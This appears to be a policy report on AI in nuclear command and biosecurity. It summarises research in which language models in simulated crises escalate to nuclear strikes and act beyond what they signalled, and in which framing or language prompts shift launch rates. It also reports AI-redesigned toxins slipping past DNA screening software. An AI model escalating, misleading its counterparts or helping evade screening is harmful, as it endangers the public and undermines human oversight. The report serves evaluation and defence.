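| China | White paper, November 2025 | Ultimate human responsibility, and human control of all relevant weapons systems |
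| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Support for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

The American, French and British promises cover actions that inform a decision, which would include warning and intelligence, while India's covers decisions but does not mention the information behind them. None of the seven statements specifies what a person must do to be in control. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Russia has opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition.

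The best-known commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is not binding and has no means of verification. It would allow either country to use AI for early warning or to recommend a nuclear strike, as long as a person made the final decision.

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, makes it US policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. This principle applies to the steps after the president has decided, so it would not prevent an AI from advising the president. It also does not prohibit any particular system.

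Some members of Congress wanted a firmer rule. Their 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 summary cites section 1638 and no later act of Congress.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

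*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States had already voted against it in committee (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). These votes do not necessarily contradict the states' own promises, because the resolution covers the whole command system, not only the decision to launch, and also calls for the elimination of nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, even on states that vote for them.

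### Fail-safe reviews

A government can sincerely promise human control without knowing where AI affects its nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) proposes that every nuclear-armed state identify where AI has this influence through a fail-safe review. Such a review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how to prevent the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

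The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines some assumptions that earlier reviewers could make: that equipment behaved largely as its designers intended, that tests could adequately validate it, and that human judgement was central to every decision. A review that accounts for AI would have to check each of these assumptions.

Reviewers might start with the information that reaches the president and trace it back through every system that contributed to it. Shanahan recommends a similar study that includes conventional weapons and intelligence networks and covers both the most likely and the most dangerous effects of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable also lists things to test, including false alarms, deliberate manipulation, changes in a model's performance over time, and how well people and AI work together under realistic conditions.

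Much of any review would be secret, so neither the public nor rival governments could judge whether it was thorough. A full review of more than 200 programmes would also probably take years. Suppliers may replace models in that time, so a government would need to examine each important change as it happened.

Reviewers of an AI adviser to a president would have no record of real use to check, so they would have to rely largely on its behaviour in simulated crises.

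## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers simulate nuclear crises by inventing scenarios in which language models play the leaders or advise them. These games can show whether a model makes the same decision when a scenario is repeated, and whether its behaviour in one kind of crisis predicts its behaviour in another.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected their answers. According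 to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

### A tournament between three models

Payne's own experiment used longer games. In each game, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One country had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had a larger army and a leader described as unpredictable. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

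On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then gave a signal (a public statement of what it would do) and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's signal or action before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each action a hidden number between −95 and 1,000. The side with the higher number generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The software also simulated accidents. Any action from nuclear signalling upwards had a 5–15% chance of becoming up to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

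Four of the seven scenarios had a deadline, set between turns 12 and 20, at which the side with more territory would win. Games in the other three could run for up to 40 turns. The table shows each model's results against the other two.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

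GPT-5.2's actions, like its results, differed between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of the open-ended games and all of the deadline games. In one scenario, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was losing to Claude on the last turn. It reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover, launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

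The opposing models also had to forecast GPT-5.2's behaviour, and its earlier restraint misled them. In one game, Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and predicted on turn 19 of 20 that it would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because it had not carried out a recent nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game.

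Claude's signals were also less reliable when the stakes were high. Its actions roughly matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had signalled in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Someone who had checked Claude's signals only in minor disputes would have trusted them too much in serious ones.

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95% of games. This figure may overstate nuclear use, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less severe. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

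### Why one set of conditions would have misled

An evaluator would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was restrained and usually lost if they ran only the open-ended games, or that it readily used nuclear threats and strikes and usually won if they ran only the deadline games. Running more open-ended games would have made the first conclusion seem more certain without showing how GPT-5.2 behaved under a deadline. The doctors in Bellot and colleagues' example had the same problem with their medical AI.

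Payne acknowledges that 21 games is a small sample. But chance is not a very likely explanation for all six of GPT-5.2's wins against other models coming in deadline games. If those wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, this would have happened only about 3% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the model's instructions said that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they said that defeat would destroy the country's political system and that "all options must be considered". The contest over minerals is better evidence that time pressure had an effect, because its description of the crisis did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games over minerals, but the winner-takes-all rule could also have contributed.

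Payne argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the most likely cause. A proper test would run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended crises did not carry over to those with deadlines.

### The same question asked five times

Long games produce few independent observations, because each decision depends on earlier ones. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used short questions instead in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in military AI, as Drinkall lists it among the companies building Thunderforge, a Pentagon system for planning and wargaming.

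Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The rest were about arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues varied which country was making the decision and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

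In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five courses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The options appeared in a random order on each run. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these recommended a threat. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

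All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts.

| Model | Prompts on which all five runs agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

A model can be fairly consistent and still give five matching answers on only 43% of prompts. If it gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would match on about 44% of them. Some disagreements were also small, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. But at least four runs agreed on only 67% of prompts, whereas about 84% would be expected at a uniform 85%, so the models must have been much less consistent on some prompts.

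The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser. On about a quarter of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. These prompts produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the other answer. The software could ask the model several times and show how the answers divided, but someone would still have to decide how to act on a three-to-two split.

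Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

A model's behaviour in one area of nuclear policy poorly predicted its behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All the models almost always answered that a country should not build nuclear weapons, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

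### Countries, added sentences and languages

The models' answers varied widely depending on which country they advised, even when the rest of the scenario stayed the same. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. North Korea had the highest rate for every model except Claude.

These differences may reflect countries' actual policies rather than errors. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser that ignored this policy would give poor advice. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish bias from knowledge of a country's policies. Either way, an evaluator who tested a model only as an adviser to the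 United States would underestimate how often it recommended nuclear options to other countries.

Added sentences had a smaller effect. When the researchers told the models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the added sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share changed significantly.

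All the prompts in that study were in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the effect of language with a much more extreme scenario. A model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. The model is told that the country's leaders expect it to win, and its instructions don't mention civilians or ethics. In a version where the country is already certain to win without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched one in 40% of runs in English, but in none in Japanese.

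Touchent then added an instruction to write all the analysis in a particular language. With the prompt still in English, Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to write the analysis in English, 37% when told to write it in Japanese, and 40% with no such instruction. Few evaluators would have thought to test the English instruction, which looks harmless because the prompt was already in English, yet it more than doubled the launch rate.

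### One model in three experiments

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent studies.

| Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Choose one of five responses for a real country (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |
| Lead a fictional country with no deadline (Payne) | 17% of games |
| Lead a fictional country with a deadline (Payne) | 100% of games |
| Advise a country that can launch without retaliation, in English (Touchent) | 100% of answers |

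The figures aren't directly comparable. A game involves many decisions and so many chances to use a nuclear weapon, Payne's counts include the more severe threats, and the researchers may have used different settings. Even so, the range is so wide that none of these percentages can be called GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use.

### From a game to a real crisis

One objection is that the models were playing a role, and a model may write what its character would do. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable and dramatic, and Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its unpredictability was a useful tool. Payne replies that every model played both countries and kept its own style in each, so the role alone cannot explain the differences between models. Role-playing could still have made all of them more aggressive.

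Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model advising a president in a real crisis might also refuse, which would be safer than recommending a launch but would give the president little help. Operators also cannot assume that a model will be more careful in a real crisis, because it might mistake the crisis for another simulation.

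The rules of these games also favour force. In Payne's, the more forceful side usually gains territory, and in Touchent's, a launch guarantees victory without penalty. Outcomes may be less severe under other rules. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most games ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the AI players' goals matter most in causing escalation. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and this instruction led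 to nuclear use.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation. Models learn nuclear strategy from published texts, which cover threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private.

League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version cannot establish whether the goals or the training texts cause the escalation. Their players could also write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list, which may explain the different results. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, separately varying the goals and the freedom to write moves. If the goal causes the escalation, an operator could reduce it by changing the instructions, although a real president will always want something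 from a crisis. New instructions may not be enough if the training texts are the cause.

Fixed options can also force an answer that a model would not otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues checked this by repeating a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. The models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of answers in the other areas, and usually proposed combining listed options or attaching conditions to them. For 28 of these 40 proposals, at least one of two reviewers judged the proposal closest to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. This suggests that the list distorted the escalation results only moderately, although the check covered just 64 of those answers. The list had a larger effect in arms control, where models rejected it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed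 cooperating on certain conditions.

People also disagree about nuclear crises. Jensen and colleagues did not test their scenarios on human experts, so nobody knows whether five experts would have agreed on more than 43% of them, or whether one expert would give the same answer five times. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model shares its biases, so running it a thousand times can give a precise but wrong result. In their simulations of the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history, which would be a serious fault in a model advising on an unprecedented crisis.

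The systems that governments buy will also differ from the standard models in these tests. Drinkall describes Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning. Results for the standard version may not apply after such further training. A test that asks a single question can't show how a model's behaviour changes over time. In Drinkall's simulations of conventional war, the models tolerated more harm to civilians in later turns than in earlier ones.

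These objections make the percentages unsafe to use as forecasts for a real crisis, but they do not undermine the finding that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its situation. If a role, a goal or a list of options can change what a model recommends, that is one more reason not to assume it will behave the same way outside a given test. The role and the goal also do not easily explain why the five identical runs disagreed, because they were the same in every run.

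Matlin (2026), in *Position*, concludes that a simulated crisis can stress-test an AI that influences decisions but cannot serve as the safety case for using one. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in a simulation, the operator has found a failure to investigate. But the operator learns little about how the model would behave in other kinds of crisis if it does not escalate in 100 simulated ones.

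### Results on newer models

Touchent tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than the Claude models in the other two studies. Touchent ran each scenario 30 times in each language. The table shows the results of the English runs.

| Model | Launches when losing | Launches when level | Launches when already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
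| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 showed restraint until defeat was otherwise certain, and then it nearly always launched. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in Payne's tournament. The pattern therefore appeared in models from two companies and in two quite different games, although both games rewarded winning. Tests in which the model's side is never about to lose would not reveal this pattern.

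Even when the sides were level, whether Opus 4.6 launched depended on the language. It launched in none of 30 English runs, which by the 3/n rule shows only that its launch rate in English is probably below 10%. When Touchent gave it the same scenario in Portuguese, it launched in 30% of runs.

These models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and their results cannot show whether later versions are more restrained. A government considering a newer model would have to run the simulations again, including crises in which its own side is losing and time is running out.

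## AI in biosecurity systems

Researchers who simulate a nuclear crisis can read the model's choice as soon as the game ends. In biology, the result of a wrong decision may take weeks to appear, and sometimes nobody would connect it with the decision. The table describes three systems that governments and companies use or are building.

| System | Role of the AI | Input | Decision | Possible errors | Who notices |
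|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Gatekeeping | The sequence and the customer's identity | Ship, hold for review or refuse | Holding a harmless order, shipping a dangerous one | The customer notices a held order, but perhaps nobody notices a dangerous one |
| Outbreak surveillance | Advisory | Reports from clinics, laboratory results, wastewater, news | Whether to warn, and how large an outbreak to expect | False alarm, wrong size, missed outbreak | Health agencies, when later counts arrive, or doctors, when patients do |
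| Automated laboratories | Advisory or acting | A goal and earlier results | Which experiment to run next | Wasted work, a false finding, a hazardous product | Staff, if they check, or a later experiment that contradicts the first |

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence, written in four chemical letters, into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In response, private organisations developed screening software, which DNA suppliers used voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

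Suppliers check both the customer and the sequence. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, many use software to search a database for the closest match to the ordered sequence. If that match is a "sequence of concern", such as a gene for a toxin or part of a controlled pathogen, the software flags the order for further inquiry. This software usually compares sequences without using a trained model.

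Sequence comparison works well for natural genes but is less reliable for designed proteins. A gene is a set of instructions for making a protein, which is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Two chains with quite different amino acid sequences can fold into nearly the same shape. Evolution has produced many such pairs, and AI design tools can now produce them on request, mostly for people who want better medicines and enzymes. A program that compares sequences may therefore fail to recognise a designed protein that works like a toxin. This is a case of distribution shift, because developers built the software around natural sequences.

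### What the Wittmann study found

Microsoft researchers and specialists from the screening industry tested how well software that screens nucleic acid synthesis orders detects AI-altered versions of proteins of concern. *Science* published the study in October 2025; an earlier version is Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The team started with 72 natural proteins, mostly toxins, and used three openly available design models to generate 76,080 altered versions on a computer, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Another AI tool predicted the shape of each version to give a rough idea of whether it might still work. Four developers of screening software then ran the sequences through their programs.

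The programs recognised nearly all the proteins in their natural form (Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*), but their results on the altered versions differed greatly. *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press account in which two programs did fairly well on the altered versions, one had mixed results, and the fourth let most of them through. Developers then updated three of the four, after which the programs detected an average of 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to have kept their function.

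Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes a ten-month effort. The team borrowed its method from computer security, where people who find a flaw tell the affected companies privately and publish only after a fix is available. An independent organisation decides who may see the sensitive data.

The 3% is hard to translate into a risk because nobody made the proteins, and some or many of the missed designs might do nothing. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested designs in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped screening. That is reassuring about the tools of 2025, but design tools have improved since.

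The 3% is also an average over designs that researchers happened to generate, and it applies only to the design models of one period. It is not a forecast of how often an adversary who looks for gaps would succeed. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) reports that the updated programs performed well in a further test, but still considers new approaches urgent.

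One such approach is to predict what a protein would do instead of looking for related proteins. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins have to obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, before moving on to more complicated pathogen functions. The screening system would then itself be a trained AI, and its operator would have to consider how it behaves on proteins unlike any in its training data.

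### Ten thousand false flags

Suppose one order in a million is dangerous, and the software flags every dangerous order but also 1% of harmless ones. In a million orders, reviewers would see one true flag and about 10,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of work for one person.

The true rate may be even lower. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, said in 2025 that the company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years (Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025)). He thinks the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. But the figure excludes any orders that screening missed.

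Looser matching would catch more redesigned proteins but also flag more harmless orders. If false flags rose from 1% to 2% of orders, reviewers would need two years instead of one to check those from each million orders.

A supplier in this position will be tempted to let an AI do the first review. If the AI correctly clears 99% of the false flags, about 100 remain, and the reviewer's work falls from 1,670 hours to 17. But the AI may also clear the dangerous order. By the 3/n rule, a supplier that wants 95% confidence that the AI clears less than 1% of dangerous orders has to test it on 300 of them and see it stop them all. In this example, the supplier would have to receive 300 million orders to get 300 real dangerous ones. Testers would therefore have to invent nearly all of them, and the test would mostly cover the kinds of dangerous order they had thought of.

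Human reviewers lack practice for the same reason. Someone who has dismissed 5,000 false flags in a row may not read the next one carefully, so an AI reviewer is not obviously worse. A supplier could compare them by planting test orders among the real ones and counting how many each stops. It could also have the AI gather what is known about the customer and the gene, and leave the decision to a person. An AI that reviews only flagged orders can't catch anything that the first program let through. If the AI and that program instead run side by side but rely on the same list of dangerous sequences, a gap in the list could make both miss the same order, which is a common-cause failure.

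### Warning of outbreaks

Surveillance systems help health agencies judge whether an outbreak has begun and how it will develop. The British government's Biothreats Radar combines official data with public information to help decide which human, animal and plant diseases need attention first. Fourteen departments and agencies use it and relied on it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The government plans to add automated detection and data from clinics, air and wastewater.

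Automated systems have given early warnings of outbreaks. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, a program at Boston Children's Hospital that scans online reports for signs of disease, issued an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. It was among the first warnings of COVID-19 outside China, but the program rated the report's seriousness at only 3 out of 5. An epidemiologist at ProMED, a disease-reporting network, had started work on a warning about four hours before HealthMap's alert and published a more detailed one about half an hour after it. The program detected the event quickly, but people were still needed to judge its importance.

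Both the success and the failure of Google Flu Trends are well documented. Official US figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness appeared one to two weeks late, so Google tried to estimate the current figures from people's searches. Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They tested 50 million common searches and kept the 45 whose frequency best matched past official figures. On held-back data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match) with the official figures across nine regions. The estimates were available within about a day.

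The model first failed within months, when it badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. That wave came in spring, and people searched differently from how they did in an ordinary winter. Google revised the model, but Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure.

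With 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 official figures to match, some searches fitted just because they were also common in winter. Google's engineers had removed one such group, searches about school basketball, by hand. Lazer and colleagues also suspected Google's changes to its search engine, which had begun to suggest further searches to users. Alarming news could also make healthy people look up symptoms. In each case the frequency of the searches changed although the amount of flu did not.

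The search data still had some value. In the period they studied, Lazer and colleagues found an average error of 0.486 for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for a simple model that used older official figures and the time of year, and 0.232 for a combination of the two. The mistake was to use the search data alone when slower but more dependable official figures were available to correct it.

### When people change what the model measures

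A change in reporting can mislead a forecaster even if the disease spreads as expected. Suppose 10,000 people catch an infection in one week and half of them appear in the official count. The next week 12,000 catch it, but many now test at home and only 30% appear, so the official count falls from 5,000 to 3,600 even though infections have risen.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True infections | 10,000 | 12,000 | up 20% |
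| Share reported | 50% | 30% | |
| Official count | 5,000 | 3,600 | down 28% |

If fewer people get tested, a model that uses only official case counts can forecast a decline while an outbreak is growing. Wastewater data helps because it includes people who don't take a test.

People also change their behaviour in response to forecasts. If a health agency predicts 50,000 cases, people may stay at home, so that only 20,000 occur. The forecast then looks wrong, although it may have been a good estimate of what would have happened without the warning. Anyone who trains or grades a model on such records has to separate bad forecasts from warnings that worked, often without being able to observe what would have happened otherwise.

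Epidemic forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths from many research groups, which used both statistical models and machine learning. About two-thirds of the models they evaluated did better than a naive baseline. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for those one week ahead. Over 20 weeks, governments change their rules and people change their habits, and data on past infections contain little information about these changes.

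### Laboratories where AI plans the experiments

AI can also choose what happens in a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says several groups have built agents that review literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. In most published cases, people still did the physical work, so the AI's role was advisory.

The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, was a team of language-model agents with different specialities and a human researcher who gave general guidance. The agents worked out how to design small antibody-like proteins that would attach to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus, and produced 92 candidates. People made and tested these, and two bound better to a recent variant. In December 2025 OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had made a routine laboratory technique 79 times as efficient.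 The model proposed changes and learned from the results, while scientists ran each modified procedure and uploaded the data.

A project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, came closer to letting an AI system act directly. To find cheaper ways of making proteins in a liquid extracted from cells, GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, received the results and designed the next ones. The companies reported in February 2026 that the laboratory had tried more than 36,000 different mixtures in six rounds, and that the cost of making one harmless test protein had fallen by 40%.

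People chose the goal and the protein, and prepared and loaded the materials. Before the robots ran an experiment, ordinary software checked that the design was complete and that the equipment could carry it out. It didn't check whether running the experiment was wise. That was acceptable here because the protein was harmless and gave the model little opportunity to cause harm, but staff would need a very different check before giving the model a pathogen to work on.

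The task also suited automation unusually well. The protein glows, so an instrument could measure success directly, and the experiment did not have to wait for living cells to grow. Much of biological research is slower. If one round takes three days, a laboratory can complete at most 33 rounds in 100 days. More copies of the model may choose better experiments, and more robots can run more experiments at once, but neither shortens a round. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore a poor basis for forecasting its progress in this kind of research.

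Staff will notice a jammed robot immediately, but a contaminated sample is harder to spot because it gives a result that looks real. The AI may plan several rounds of experiments around that result before an experiment fails to replicate. Deliberate interference may look the same. The UK government's 2026 report warns that attackers could corrupt the biological data that models train on or manipulate the hardware of automated laboratories.

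In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research that also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting such research. An institution would find it hard to evaluate and report research if nobody on its staff had looked at what an AI system planned to make.

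### Slow feedback and harm that spreads

An outbreak can take much longer to notice than an equipment failure such as a broken pump, which an operator usually notices within minutes. An infected person may feel well for days and then visit a doctor who suspects something common, while the pathogen continues to spread. If cases double every three days, an outbreak grows to about 25 times its size during a two-week delay in noticing it.

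Counting expected accidents, as the water company could, is therefore not enough. The damage from one missed pathogen depends on how far it spreads before anyone responds, and almost all the expected harm may come from a single case, so a low average error rate is little reassurance. Toxins, by contrast, harm the people they reach but do not multiply. Most of the proteins in the study by Wittmann and colleagues were toxins, so its results are much weaker evidence of how well screening protects against something that can cause a pandemic.

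Feedback is even weaker for software that screens orders. If the software lets a dangerous order through and the buyer never uses it, no evidence of the error appears. A supplier that has gone ten years without a known incident may have excellent software or may have had no dangerous customers, and its record would look the same either way.

Biology also differs from missile warning in that AI keeps changing what the defence has to detect. The sunlight that misled the Soviet satellite in 1983 looks much the same today, so engineers had to correct for it only once. But every new protein-design model can produce sequences unlike those developers last used to test their screening software. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated screening system. According to the paper, advances in protein design will probably make the system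 gradually less effective, although screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years.

The same advances also help defend against biological threats. The UK government reports that a University of Cambridge team has developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, intended to protect against a whole family of viruses, including mutated ones. Google DeepMind has built a prototype, SynthID Bio, that marks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as an aid to screening. A supplier could use the mark to recognise that an unfamiliar sequence came from a known tool, but it can't help with proteins from tools that don't add it.

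The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools were judged to have high potential for misuse, and more than half of these were fully open source. Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. This is a reason to focus on the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, although Schneier expects AI's ability to create something deadly to advance faster than its ability to detect the components.

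It is hard to tell whether the defence is ahead at any moment. In one case, cooperative researchers were the first to find a weakness in screening software, and the update took ten months. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised their work but asked which vulnerabilities remain unknown.

### Rules on synthesis screening

Governments long left screening to the companies that sell DNA, and suppliers that screened had to compete with others that saved money by not doing so. At the end of 2026, the United States has a binding screening policy for part of its market, the European Union has a proposal, and the United Kingdom has guidance.

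| | Instrument | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Recipients of federal money for life sciences, and suppliers that want to sell to them | In stages until October 2027 |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Suppliers of certain high-risk products and of synthesis machines | Not yet law |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance from 2024 | Nobody, though it addresses all users and suppliers | In use, with a law under consideration |

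The American policy, described by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), replaces a framework from 2024. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and attack the screening systems itself to find weaknesses, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

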